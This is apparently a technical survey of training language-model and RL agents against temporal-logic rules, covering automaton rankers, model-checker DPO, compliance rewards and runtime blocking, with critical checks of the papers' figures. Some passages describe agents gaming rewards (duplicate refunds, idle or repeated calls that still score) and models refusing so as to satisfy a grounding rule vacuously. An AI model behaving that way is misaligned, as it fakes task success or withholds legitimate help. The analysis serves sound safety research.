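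The penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model also changes which policy scores best. When the model's own sampling is the only source of randomness, the policy that maximises E[r] − β · KL multiplies the reference model's odds of satisfying the formula by e^(1/β). If the reference model satisfies it in 1% of runs, the best-scoring policy satisfies it in 99.6% of runs with β = 0.1. With β = 0.5 the figure is only 6.9%, so even perfect training would leave the model violating the formula in most runs.

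The PAC guarantee has little practical value for language models, because its bound on the number of samples grows with the number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Language models learn from far fewer examples because they generalise, and none of these theorems covers generalisation.

Training may also miss rare events. Suppose the payments system reports a failed refund as successful in one conversation out of 10,000. A training run of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of never including such a case, so a model that would handle it badly can still earn a perfect score. After release, even a model that satisfies its formula in 99.9% of conversations has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without a violation.

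## Letting an automaton or model checker rank outputs in place of people

In preference learning, people's only task is to choose the better of two outputs. An automaton or model checker can do this instead, and the developer can leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

A ranking is often easier to get right than a numeric reward. In earlier examples, a point for every notice made it worthwhile to refund the same customer twice, and a reward for progress favoured a robot that reached its first flag early and never finished. A ranker only has to put the finished run above the unfinished one, without measuring how much better it is, so the developer has fewer numbers to tune.

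The learning algorithm still has to turn rankings into scores, and a perfectly consistent ranker provides little information about how far apart those scores should be. When people disagree, the extent of their disagreement indicates the size of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an output that 95% of judges prefer should score about three points more than its rival. A program ranks the same output first every time, and no finite gap corresponds to 100%, so training can keep reducing the loss −log σ(gap) by widening the gap without limit. Some methods use a loss that stops at a fixed gap, but the developer has to choose that gap, and it doesn't reflect how much better the preferred output is.

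### Reinforcement learning from automaton feedback

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, used an automaton as the ranker for agents in simulated environments. The name stands for reinforcement learning from automaton feedback. A person writes an automaton whose transitions correspond to subgoals, such as collecting wood or delivering an item, and a program scores each run τ:

score(τ) = w_s · N_s(τ) − w_d · d(τ)

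N_s is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and d is the agent's distance from the next subgoal when the run ended. The run with the higher score is preferred, and equal scores count as a tie. Alinejad and colleagues call the score "only an ordinal signal" and never add it to the agent's reward.

The developer still sets the weights w_s and w_d by hand, but choosing them takes less care than choosing the numbers in a reward. Suppose an agent on a five-by-five grid has to collect wood, stone and iron in that order. One run collects the wood and ends one cell from the stone. Another collects both wood and stone but ends eight cells from the iron, the greatest distance on the grid. With w_s = 10 and w_d = 1, the runs score 9 and 12, so the second correctly ranks higher. With w_s = 5, they score 4 and 2, so the first wrongly ranks higher. On this grid, any ratio of w_s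 to w_d above 8 ranks a run with more completed subgoals higher, and raising the ratio further changes no labels.

For a support agent with the subgoals v, r and n, this score would settle the ties that rules A and B leave open. If the automaton ignores events that come too early, v r n completes three subgoals, v r two, r v n one and the empty trace none. This ranks v r n above the empty trace, as it should, but it also ranks r v n above the empty trace, even though r v n contains an unverified refund. The score measures progress and has no term for breaking a prohibition. A conversation also has no obvious equivalent of distance.

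The ranked pairs train a network that assigns a reward to each step, based on the state of the task, the state of the automaton and the agent's action. The discounted sum of these rewards over a run is its learned return R̂. For a pair in which τ⁺ is preferred to τ⁻, the loss is

L = max(0, m − (R̂(τ⁺) − R̂(τ⁻)))

With a margin m of 1, a preferred run that leads by 1.5 points adds nothing to the loss, one that leads by 0.4 adds 0.6, and one that trails by 0.5 adds 1.5. The network turns a judgement about a whole run into feedback at every step, which a single point for acceptance doesn't provide.

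In the static version of the method, an agent acts at random, the program ranks the agent's runs, and the network learns a reward from those rankings. The reward then stays fixed while the policy trains. In the dynamic version, the program also ranks runs from the improving policy, and training alternates between the reward and the policy. This should help on long tasks, because random behaviour rarely reaches the later subgoals and so provides few examples of them to compare.

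Alinejad and colleagues also describe a score based on a teacher agent trained on a simpler version of the task. They record the average value of each automaton transition to the teacher, then score a run by summing these values over its transitions. The teacher needs its own reward to learn from, so this version still requires some reward design. But the values carry over to larger environments. On grids of up to 20 by 20 cells, student agents learned faster when the teacher's values contributed to the ranking.

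### What the near-optimality theorem assumes

Alinejad and colleagues prove that the method learns a nearly optimal policy under four assumptions:

- There is a true return R*, and it is higher by at least a fixed amount for whichever run the automaton prefers.
- The reward network can represent the same ordering as R*.
- With high probability, the learned return is within ε_r of R* on most trajectories.
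- The agent tries every action in every state of the product MDP infinitely often.

The policy's expected true return is then at most ε_r + ε_t below the best possible, where ε_t accounts for trajectories on which the learned return has a larger error.

The proof relies mostly on the third assumption, that the learned return is already close to the true one. The best policy for the learned return is then bound to be nearly the best for the true return. Comparisons alone can't ensure this closeness. Suppose three runs have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and the network learns 0, 1 and 2, which puts every pair in the right order. One policy always produces the middle run. Another produces the best run 20% of the time and the worst run otherwise. Their true expected returns are 1 and 2, so the second policy is better, but their learned expected returns are 1 and 0.4, so training chooses the first.

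The theorem also doesn't bound ε_t, which could be large if the trained policy behaves very differently from the policy that supplied the ranked runs. R* need not be the probability of satisfying the formula, since the theorem allows any return that agrees with the automaton's ordering. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problems with discounted rewards described in the previous section.

### Results in six environments

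The researchers tested RLAF on six tasks whose subgoals have to happen in a certain order.

| Environment | Task |
|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest (5 × 5 grid) | collect wood, stone and iron in order, then craft a sword |
| Dungeon Quest (7 × 7 grid) | get a key, a sword from a locked chest and a shield, then defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman (6 × 6 grid) | alternate between collecting wood and making tools, then go home with three tools |
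| Building Bridge (8 × 8 grid) | collect wood and iron in either order, then build a bridge |
| Mountain Car Collection | collect three items in order on hilly ground with limited energy, then return to base |
| Warehouse Robotics (12 state variables) | fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, then pick up and deliver an item |

They compared the static and dynamic versions with four alternatives: a hand-written reward, a simple reward of 1 per subgoal with a small penalty per step, a reward machine, and an LTL-based method that uses potential-based shaping. The main measure was reward per step of experience. The dynamic version became the most efficient method in two of the four grid worlds, and both versions were competitive and often ahead in the other two. Both beat every alternative in Mountain Car Collection and Warehouse Robotics. They also built continuous versions of the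 four grid worlds, where the dynamic version again led as training progressed.

Some details of the baselines make these results less convincing. The paper's main text says the reward machine gives 1 point per valid transition, but the appendix says it gives 5, plus 10 for finishing and a penalty for subgoals out of order. The printed potential for the LTL-based method is the distance to acceptance, which falls as the agent makes progress, so shaping would penalise every step forward. If the code matches the formula, this would have slowed the baseline's learning.

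The researchers also checked whether their rankings made sense in Dungeon Quest, using the score based on the teacher's values. Over 200 runs, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward the agent collected and a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed. This is expected, because the score is built from progress through the automaton. In a more informative test, the researchers continued each of 200 partial runs 50 times from the point where it stopped. The partial run's score correlated with later success at r = 0.84. Runs that scored above the median went on to succeed 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest. The researchers did not repeat these tests for the score based on subgoals and distance, which produced the main results.

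RLAF needs a hand-written automaton and full knowledge of the environment's state. The experiments trained policies with Q-learning or a related algorithm for continuous actions, and used no language model.

### DPO from automated feedback

A language model had already learned from machine-ranked pairs two years earlier. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, to write driving instructions. (This is Yunhao Yang's group at the University of Texas at Austin, not the Yang of the sampling theorem in the previous section.)

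The ranker was a model checker, a program that proves whether every possible run of a finite model satisfies a formula. If one run doesn't, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. This is a stricter test than checking recorded traces, because it includes situations that never came up in a recording. But a model checker can't read English, so the instructions have to become an automaton first:

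1. The language model writes several sets of steps for a task, such as turning right at a traffic light.
2. It rewrites each set using only ten fixed propositions, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser breaks the rewritten steps into verb phrases and conditions and builds a controller, an automaton with one state per step.
4. A program combines the controller with a world model, which people supply. The world model describes how traffic lights, cars and pedestrians can change.
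5. The model checker NuSMV tests the combination against 15 traffic rules in LTL, from every possible starting situation.
6. For each pair of answers to the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred output, and the pairs go to DPO.

The world model excludes impossible situations from the check. A traffic light with the propositions red, yellow and green has 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false, but only three can occur, and they follow one another in a fixed order. The ten driving propositions have 1,024 combinations, including impossible ones.

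In the right-turn task, NuSMV found a rule violation that Yang and colleagues argue a person reading the instructions would be unlikely to notice. Before training, the model's instructions were to watch the light, move forward on green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians on the right if no car was coming, and then turn. In the run NuSMV found, the driver looks left and sees no car, but while the driver checks for pedestrians, the light turns red and a car approaches from the left. The instructions don't require a second look, so the driver turns in front of the car. After training, the model wrote instructions to check for cars and pedestrians together immediately before the turn, and these satisfied all 15 rules.

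In a left-turn example, the trained model dropped a sensible precaution. The original instructions were to wait for the green left-turn light, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn, which broke a rule about turning without the green light. The trained model's instructions satisfied all 15 rules but no longer mentioned oncoming traffic. None of the rules requires a driver with a green left-turn light to check for oncoming cars, so the ranking gave the model no reason to keep that step. A human annotator might have preferred the instructions that included it.

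Yang and colleagues trained on about 3,000 pairs and tested the model every 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Over 200 epochs, the share of the 15 rules that its plans satisfied rose from about 60% to 90%. The share also rose on driving tasks that were not in the training data. However, the test used the same rules and world model as the ranking, so it doesn't show whether the model would follow a new traffic rule. The researchers expected some overfitting to the driving domain and considered it acceptable in a specialised model.

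As a second check, they ran the plans in Carla, a driving simulator, recorded which propositions and actions occurred, and tested these traces against the first five rules. Each rule was satisfied in a larger share of runs after training than before. The simulator test matters because the model checker's proof applies to a real system only if the world model includes every change that can happen there, and the procedure assumes that every action succeeds. The test provides partly independent evidence, but only for a third of the rules.

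Counting satisfied rules is a crude way to rank plans. A plan that only ever stops would satisfy 12 of the 15 rules, breaking only the three that require the car to move eventually, two after a green light and one at a stop sign with no cars coming. Its score of 80% is well above the untrained model's 60%. Weighting every rule equally can also put dangerous plans first. A plan that broke only the rule against driving straight ahead with a pedestrian in front would satisfy 14 rules and outrank the plan that never moves. Compliance scores such as AgentLTL's can give the rules different weights.

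### A missing pair of brackets

The fifth traffic rule forbids turning right while a car is approaching from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. In the version that Yang and colleagues published at the MLSys conference in 2024, it appears as follows:

G ¬turn right ∨ ¬(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right)

Without brackets around the whole expression, G applies only to "¬turn right". The formula then means that either the driver never turns right, or there is no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right at the first step. The intended rule is

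G(¬turn right ∨ ¬(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right))

Two traces show the difference.

| Trace | Intended rule | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| The road is clear at first, then a car comes from the left and the driver turns right | fails | holds |
| A car is coming from the left at first, and the driver waits for it to pass before turning right | holds | fails |

The printed rule gets both cases wrong. As a label in a simulator, it would be harmful because it would approve the dangerous turn whenever the road was clear at the start. Under the same rule, NuSMV would reject even the careful right-turn plan, because NuSMV tests every starting situation and that plan allows the second trace.

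The mistake seems to be only in the printed text. The careful plan passed all 15 rules, which it could not have done under the printed version. The appendix to the 2023 preprint also lists the rule correctly, and its NuSMV code puts the brackets in the right place. The second rule lacks a closing bracket too, but a parser would reject that formula. The fifth rule is valid LTL with the wrong meaning, so anyone who copied it from the paper into a ranker would get no warning.

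### Filters, learned verifiers and matched pairs

A later paper, *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), used the model checker as a filter. GPT-4o-mini wrote short robot programs, and only those that satisfied every rule became examples for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In one rejected program, the robot stopped for a pedestrian but didn't check for a second one before driving on.

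With 100 examples and three rules, fine-tuning raised the probability of a compliant program by more than 50%, to nearly 100%. On two other robots with different rules, the average improvement was about 30%. Filtering needs no pairs, but it discards programs that satisfy two of the three rules as well as those that satisfy none. In this experiment, the simpler method of including one worked example in the prompt improved compliance about as much as fine-tuning did.

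In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the model checker's verdicts to rules that exist only in English. A language model judges whether a plan follows a rule and explains why, and the model checker then tests the same plan against a formula for that rule. From 400 such cases, covering 15 rules, a small network learns which explanations tend to accompany correct judgements. For a new English rule, the network estimates the probability that the language model's judgement is correct. In one case, the language model judged that a plan failed to avoid pedestrians. The network gave a 97.1% probability that this was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied.

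These estimates were used to rank 200 pairs of plans for DPO on GPT-4.1-mini. The trained model's compliance rate was 10% to 20% above those of the fine-tuning baselines. Replacing the model checker with a language model means that nobody has to write a formula for each new rule, but the ranking then depends on a learned estimate, which can be wrong. The language model is also slower, taking up to three seconds per plan, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the model checker.

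If one drone flight in a pair satisfies a formula and the other violates it, but the two also differ in task or starting position, the model could learn from those differences instead. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired simulated flights only if they had the same task and similar starting conditions. A monitor used robustness to choose flights that clearly satisfied or violated a formula in signal temporal logic.

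The model, which controls a drone from camera images and instructions, first imitated the satisfying flights and then learned from the pairs. It also received the formula as an input, so it could follow formulas it had never seen. After both stages, it satisfied the formulas 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the original model, while success on the ordinary task fell by at most 1.8 points. The preference stage used identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs, which prevents consistent labels from widening the gap endlessly.

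The same substitution works without temporal logic. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes formal descriptions of planning problems, and a planner's checks supply all the preference labels for DPO.

### Revising the prompt instead of the model

In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a model checker's feedback to improve prompts and left the language model's weights unchanged. GPT-4o wrote a driving plan directly in NuSMV's input language. The loss was the share of rules that the plan broke, so breaking 3 of 15 rules gave a loss of 0.2. One language model then used this result to criticise the prompt, and another rewrote it. They repeated this process ten times, with 20 plans each time.

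The experiments compared the revised prompts with simpler prompts and with DPO from automated feedback. They also tested the same prompts and fine-tuned model on an indoor delivery robot and a robot arm, with new propositions and rules. The table gives the average share of rules satisfied.

| Method | Main test | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules included in the prompt | 1.3% | 45% | 43% | 60% |
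| Worked examples in the prompt | 80.0% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| LAD-VF | 86.0% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| LAD-VF with worked examples | 95.0% | – | – | – |
| DPO from automated feedback | 97.8% | 90% | 63% | 75% |

Fine-tuning scored highest on the main test but lost much of its advantage on the other robots, while the revised prompts kept nearly all of theirs. The robot comparisons used only 20 tasks each. Worked examples also transferred well, but people had to write new ones for each robot. Developers can also read what changed in a revised prompt, and revising prompts works with models they can't fine-tune.

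The score of 1.3% for a prompt that included the rules is implausibly low, since even a plan that always stops should satisfy most traffic rules, and the same approach scored 45% on the outdoor robot. Many of the plans may have been invalid programs. It is also unclear how many rules were used for the 86.0% score. The paper says 15 in one place, but the score matches its result for three rules and five propositions. The score fell to 71.0% with ten rules and to 70.7% with eleven propositions, so prompt revision may come close to fine-tuning only when there are few rules.

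### What people still supplied

All these methods remove people from the individual comparisons, but people still had to describe the domain and decide what counts as good behaviour.

| Method | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| RLAF | the automaton, the labelling function, a measure of distance and the score's weights |
| DPO from automated feedback | driving tasks, propositions and actions, the world model and 15 formulas |
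| Filtering with a model checker | task descriptions, the robot's functions and their matching propositions, and the formulas |
| RepV | task descriptions, the robot's functions, and 15 English rules with a formula for each |
| Logic-VLA | the drone's tasks, the measured signals and the range of formulas to generate |
| LAD-VF | task descriptions, propositions and formulas, with new propositions and formulas for each robot |

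This work doesn't grow with the number of pairs, but it can cost more than the labels it replaces. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues calculated, having people rank the 3,000 driving pairs would have cost $3,900 to $4,650. That would pay for only four or five days of a specialist's time at the $1,000 a day assumed earlier. Modelling several kinds of intersection and checking 15 formulas could easily take longer.

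Label quality is a better reason to use a model checker. An annotator would probably have approved the first right-turn plan, and the rules approved a left-turn plan that didn't check for oncoming traffic. Human and machine rankings may therefore catch different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. But neither the RLAF experiments nor the 2023 driving study had people rank the same pairs, so there is no measurement of how often the two would disagree.

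## Training language-model agents on a compliance score

In the driving studies, the language model wrote plans in advance and a model checker evaluated them. A support agent instead calls a tool, reads the result and then decides what to do next. The log of its calls is already close to a trace, so a program can score each run against the formulas, and GRPO can train the model on that score.

### Formulas over tool calls

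A tool call has a name, arguments and a result, and the software that executes the calls records them in order. Vissa, Mane and colleagues point out in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) that this makes tool use well suited to automatic checking, because a program can inspect the arguments and the order directly. For most calls, the labelling function needs only the tool's name and whether the call succeeded.

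A formula can also apply to the text itself. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) enforces LTLf formulas on generated words, for example that "cat" and "politician" must both appear before the text ends. A language model writes in tokens, which are often parts of words. "Cat" takes one token and "politician" three, so the program must track half-written words as well as the automaton's state. *TRIDENT* does not train the model. While the model writes, the program blocks any token that would leave too little room to reach an accepting state. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly uses an automaton to make a phrase such as "gets cold" appear.

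Rules of conduct rarely depend on exact wording, though. If an agent writes "I've refunded your order" without issuing the refund, a formula over tool calls would detect the missing payment, but a formula over words would not.

### Scoring the four traces

A compliance score gives each formula a weight and measures the share of the total weight that a run satisfies:

C = 1 − (weight of the violated formulas) / (weight of all formulas)

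Suppose rule A (no refund before verification) has weight 3 and rule B (a notice after every refund) has weight 1. If GRPO samples the four earlier traces as one group, their scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.31.

| Trace | Violated rule | Compliance score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| v r n | none | 1 | 0.82 |
| v r | B | 0.75 | 0 |
| r v n | A | 0.25 | −1.63 |
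| (empty) | none | 1 | 0.82 |

The weights determine which of the two breaches counts as worse. They also help GRPO learn from failures. If a group contains only v r and r v n, the model would learn nothing from an all-or-nothing reward, whereas the compliance scores give the runs advantages of 1 and −1.

But the empty run gets the same advantage as the correct one, and doing nothing is easier to learn, so the reward also needs a term for completing the task. Let T be 1 if a customer who is owed a refund receives it and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be 0.75 · C + 0.25 · T. The four runs then score 1, 0.81, 0.44 and 0.75, with advantages of 1.23, 0.31, −1.54 and 0, so the correct run no longer ties with the empty one for the highest score.

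The task term's weight can also be too large. If C and T each have a weight of 0.5, the unverified refund scores 0.625 and the idle run 0.5, so training rewards breaking rule A more than doing nothing. With these rule weights, the task term's weight has to stay below 3/7 of the total (about 43%) to prevent this.

Even a well-balanced score doesn't identify which call was wrong. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In r v n, training discourages the verification and the notice as much as the premature refund. Only a comparison with other runs that contain the same calls can show that the order was the problem.

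### Rules with arguments

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, trained a language model on a compliance score of this kind. Their formulas belong to a first-order version of LTL, which can refer to the arguments and results of calls. This closes a gap in rule A. With a single proposition v, verifying one customer would permit a refund to another. A first-order rule can say

∀x ∈ refunded customers: ¬refund(x) W verify(x)

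The program collects the customers who received refunds from the log, puts each one in place of x and checks the resulting formulas separately.

Under the formal definitions, Called(search) is true at every step if the agent called the search tool at any point in the run. The formula G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) therefore holds even if the only citation came before the search. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by expressing order through special predicates such as Before(v, r), which compares the position of the first verification with that of the first refund.

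Elkoussy and Perez sort their constraints into six layers, so that an agent doesn't lose its whole score for one arithmetic mistake. The examples below show what the layers might look like for a support task whose correct solution is v r n.

| Layer | Example | Weight per constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | the agent issues a refund and does not refuse one | 2 |
| 2. Arguments given in the prompt | it verifies the customer number in the request | 1.5 |
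| 3. Complete sequence | v, r and n occur in that order | 4 |
| 4. Order of pairs | v comes before r; r comes before n | 3 each |
| 5. Number of calls | exactly one refund | 3 |
| 6. Exact arguments | the refund matches the amount calculated from the order | 1 |

The weights in this example add up to 17.5. The trace r v n violates the complete sequence and one of the pairs, so it loses 7 points and scores 0.6. The trace v r also scores 0.6. The empty trace scores 0, because Before is false when either call is missing and every other constraint here also requires a call.

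These constraints reward the agent for acting, but they describe the solution to only one task. A question about opening hours would need different constraints. Rules A and B apply to every conversation, even when nobody has worked out the right sequence of calls in advance. The training results below are therefore evidence about scoring runs against known solutions, which is easier than enforcing general rules of conduct.

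### The training run

Elkoussy and Perez generated tasks from artificial integer-arithmetic tools with names such as tool_a. One task asks the model to call tool_a with 1, 2, 3 and so on, add each even result once and each odd result twice, and stop when the total reaches 10. The first two calls return 2 and 5, so the total is 2 + 10 = 12. A program carries out each task correctly, records the answer and the sequence of calls (the "gold trace"), and then derives the constraints from that trace.

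The reward combines three terms:

R = 0.5 · C + 0.25 · Acc + 0.25 · e^(−d)

Acc is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d is the minimum total weight of the edits needed to turn the model's trace into the gold trace. Adding, removing or replacing a call counts as 1, and correcting its arguments counts as 0.5. In the support example, v r is one edit from v r n and would score 0.37 for closeness, while r v n is two edits away and would score 0.14.

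The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 examples from 15 task patterns. Each example needed three to eight calls. They left the model's weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters, small matrices added to some of its layers. GRPO sampled 16 runs per example, 4,800 in all, and training took about 317 hours on one desktop-sized machine.

The table compares the model before and after training. The first four rows cover held-out tasks of about the same length as the training tasks. The remaining rows cover the full benchmark and three groups within it. Tasks in the full benchmark take up to 50 calls.

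| Test | Compliance | Correct answers | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patterns, new numbers (83 tasks) | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| The same with extra calls (100) | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 6.2 → 5.6 |
| Two unseen patterns (39) | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| Renamed tools (39) | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |
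| – longer versions of training patterns | 0.616 → 0.878 | 30.0% → 73.3% | 36.5 → 8.4 |
| – new combinations of familiar parts | 0.525 → 0.724 | 4.2% → 49.5% | 64.0 → 10.0 |
| – no counterpart in training | 0.606 → 0.724 | 13.3% → 46.7% | 10.5 → 4.9 |

The gains with renamed tools suggest that the model learned more than a list of names. On the full benchmark, the model improved partly because it stopped calling tools repeatedly without making progress. That can't explain the gains on the shorter tasks, where the number of calls barely changed.

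Elkoussy and Perez consider the last group their strongest evidence for a transferable skill. However, it contains only one of the benchmark's 12 task patterns, so the rise from 13.3% to 46.7% means about ten more correct runs out of 30.

After training, the model still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branching. The researchers suggest that the reward gives no guidance when a model can't produce even part of the right trace. On a simpler nested-loop pattern, accuracy fell from six correct answers out of seven (85.7%) to one (14.3%). The researchers describe the earlier success as nearly vacuous, saying that the untrained model wrote very short traces that skipped the loop but happened to satisfy the constraints. This is hard to reconcile with its scores, because the untrained model also gave the right number in six cases, and constraints on the complete sequence and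 the number of calls should have caught a missing loop. Training may have damaged a skill the model already had.

### Whether the formulas produced the gains

The paper and its appendices include no ablation, which would repeat the training with one part of the reward removed. They also include no training run that rewarded only correct answers. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the formulas alone.

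All three reward terms improved during training: closeness rose from 0.30 to 0.78, the answer score from 0.30 to 0.73, and compliance from 0.51 to 0.77. Elkoussy and Perez argue that this joint rise rules out the possibility that the model learned to satisfy the constraints with useless traces. It is good evidence against that failure, but it doesn't show which term caused the improvement. The constraints and the closeness term both come from the gold trace, so rewarding closeness, measured by edit distance, might have been enough without any logic. Ordinary fine-tuning on the gold traces might also have worked, and would have taken less compute. Elkoussy and Perez tested only one model and report no repeated training runs.

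Vissa and colleagues obtained large gains from a similar reward without temporal logic. They used GRPO to train small Qwen models on simulated versions of Jira and Confluence, two workplace programs for tracking tasks and writing shared pages. The reward gave points for each correct argument and for checking that an item existed before changing it, and deducted points for duplicate or invented calls. Average rewards on the four types of task started between 0.35 and 0.92 and rose to between 0.95 and 1. Each type had only 6 to 12 prompts, and the researchers did not test the models on new ones, so they may have memorised the solutions.

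The reward for a fifth type of task gave 0.25 points per tool call, up to a maximum of 1, with no penalty for excess calls. One run changed a ticket's status nine times and still got full marks. The temporal formula G(t → ¬X F t), where t is a status change, allows at most one such change, so it would have failed that run. The researchers tuned each reward through trial runs and doubt that this tuning would scale to hundreds of functions, but they expect that a program could derive much of the reward from the tools' documentation.

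Other work from 2026 instead uses GRPO to train models to write temporal-logic formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) rewards translations that pass a symbolic checker. Ping and colleagues train their drone translator with rewards for valid syntax and textual similarity to a reference formula. Neither reward measures whether an agent obeys the formula. Wang and colleagues' drone controller does learn to obey formulas, but from ranked pairs of flights.

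### Blocking calls while the agent runs

The same constraints can control an agent without training it. Before each call, a program adds the proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether this would make a violation certain. This check works for safety rules such as A but not for liveness rules such as B. *MENTOR* (2026) also checks LTL rules before each call.

Elkoussy and Perez tested two versions on seven models they had not trained. "Block-and-warn" stops the call and explains the problem, but lets the model override the warning by immediately repeating the same call exactly. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. The table gives the results for block-and-warn.

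| Model | Compliance, unaided → with warnings | Correct answers, unaided → with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 → 0.717 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 → 0.961 | 50.8% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 → 0.829 | 43.3% → 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 → 0.867 | 55.6% → 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 → 0.896 | 98.9% → 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 → 0.823 | 94.4% → 71.1% |
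| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 → 0.891 | 82.8% → 76.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered accuracy for five. The average accuracy gain of two percentage points comes entirely from Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper's statement that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures therefore doesn't match its appendix. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven models, because an agent can't correct its mistakes once its run is terminated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 55.6% to 32.5%.

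The models seldom repeated a blocked call. The rate was highest, at about 4%, for constraints on arguments given in the prompt.

Most unaided failures involved the order of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the complete sequence. A reward for correct answers would have missed those violations. Some may have been harmless, because the arithmetic tools return the same result whenever the model calls them, so it can process a list in a different order and get the same total. Blocking harmless calls could also explain why accuracy fell for strong models. Order does matter when a refund requires verification, because checking the customer afterwards does not undo the payment.

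### A rule that refusals satisfy

Elkoussy and Perez also wrote a rule against answering from memory. Every file, function or other identifier in the final answer must appear in something the agent read during the run:

∀e ∈ entities in the answer: e ∈ entities in the tool results

Three models were asked where to find functions and classes in 16 public Python projects. An ordinary prompt told the models to look at the code, while a stricter one told them to refuse if they couldn't find the answer in a file they had opened. A refusal names no entities, so it satisfies the rule vacuously.

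The strict prompt made all three models comply more often, but 16.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's compliant answers were refusals, as were 71.4% of Gemma-4-31B's and 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's. No model gave answers that were both correct and compliant more than 4.1% of the time. The rule also accepts some wrong answers. If the agent opens the wrong file and names it as the location, the rule counts that file as supported because the agent read it.

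The researchers suggest that models rely more on memory when a project is popular. According to the main text, accuracy under the ordinary prompt fell from 52% to 24% as projects became less popular. The appendix reverses these figures, giving 52% for the least popular projects and 24% for the most popular. If the appendix is right, the accuracy figures don't support the researchers' explanation.

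The grounding rule was not part of the training reward. If it had been the whole reward, a model could have earned the maximum by refusing every question. The support agent's reward needs a term for doing the task for the same reason. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) proposes an audit of which parts of a specification influenced a trained policy.

### Training through the automaton

GRPO samples whole runs and learns from their scores. With a differentiable logic loss, training is instead based on how the probability of satisfying the formula would change if the model made a particular event slightly more or less likely. Robotics researchers have used such losses for years. For instance, *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) replaces the minimum and maximum in a robustness score with smooth approximations.

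*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that, like language models, generate a run one token at a time. The method turns the automaton into a set of matrices, one per event, and tracks the probability of being in each state. The table shows this calculation for rules A and B, using the four-state automaton from earlier and made-up probabilities for three steps.

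| After step | Event probabilities | q0: unverified | q1: nothing owed | q2: notice owed | q3: rule A violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | v 0.8, r 0.1, n 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | v 0.2, r 0.7, n 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 3 | v 0.1, n 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.765 | 0.056 | 0.17 |

The accepting states are q0 and q1, so the run satisfies both rules with probability 0.774, and the loss is −log 0.774 ≈ 0.26. If the model shifted the 0.1 probability from an immediate refund to verification, the probability of satisfying both rules would rise to 0.867 and the loss would fall to 0.14. Training can use the gradient of this loss directly.

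The example assumes that each step's probabilities are the same whatever happened before. A real model's next prediction depends on the events it has already chosen, and a definite choice has no slope. The method therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and converts them into a vector close to a definite choice, such as (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). The model receives this vector as its next input, so the calculation remains differentiable. Several sampled runs give an estimate P of the probability of satisfying the formula, and training minimises

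L = α · (−log P) + (1 − α) · L_data

L_data is the usual loss for predicting recorded runs, and α sets the weight of the logic.

Ansarifard and colleagues tested this on a small grid with coloured goals and bombs, using only recorded runs. They trained a Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired total reward, and a Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence. They trained each model three times at each setting. One formula was G ¬bomb, and the other also required F goal.

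| Model and formula | Formula satisfied, without → with logic loss | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
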